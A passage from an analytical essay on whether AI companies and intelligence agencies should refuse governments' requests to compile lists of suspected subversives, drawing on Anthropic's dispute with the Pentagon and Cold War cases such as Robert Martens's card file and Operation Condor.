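If a careful company refuses, the government can buy from a less careful one. Rozenshtein expects this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". The record largely supports both predictions. IBM lost the contract for South Africa's pass records to a British company, and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

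A company should therefore not claim that its refusal will save the people on the list, because refusing may only delay the list. Delay can still be worth something, and replacing a supplier may take longer than it seems when a new contract is signed quickly. In October 2026, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude.

Suppliers can also reduce the problem by acting together, as the UN Guiding Principles recommend. OpenAI took a small step when it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms it had, though those terms allowed "all lawful purposes". A company that refuses also avoids knowingly helping with the abuse, which affects its own responsibility even though it does not protect the victims.

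### Influence and lawful benefits

A supplier or agency that cuts ties with a customer or partner loses its chance to restrain them, and it may also lose intelligence that saves lives. The Air India bombing showed the danger of disregarding a partner's warnings, and Guatemala found another supplier in Israel after it rejected American military aid. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should therefore consider whether leaving would do harm.

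Influence only helps if someone uses it. Two decades of American involvement improved the Guatemalan police's record-keeping but did not make them more restrained, and the embassy in Jakarta does not seem to have used its lists to bargain for anyone's life. The CIA did better when it objected to Operation Condor's planned station in Miami, which never opened.

An agency can also usually offer part of the help an ally requests. In the invented case, it could decline to rank the party's members but offer to examine the bomb fragments or trace the phones used near the two attacks. An ally that mainly wanted to find the bombers would have reason to accept. If the ally insisted on the membership rolls, the agency would learn that the list was meant for something other than finding the bombers.

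### Whether the Cold War cases still apply

Western agencies now work under laws that did not exist when Robert Martens handed over his cards. The United States has congressional intelligence committees and the FISA court, and Canada forbids its officials to share information if a substantial risk of mistreatment remains. Many agencies would probably reject a request that used the word "subversives", whatever their supplier's contract said. The known cases also exaggerate how often intelligence sharing leads to harm, because historians and journalists investigate cooperation that ended in killings, while refusals and harmless exchanges mostly stay secret.

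Much of the evidence is recent. Britain helped send Abdel Hakim Belhaj to Libya in 2004, and Unit 8200 began storing Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's servers in 2022. The American reforms of the 1970s also gave the least protection to foreigners, the people a partner service is most likely to ask about.

Modern technology also changes the comparison. Martens needed about two years to build his card file, taking most of the names from the communists' own publications. Using records that somebody else had already collected, a model could rank the members of a whole movement for a user who knew nothing about them.
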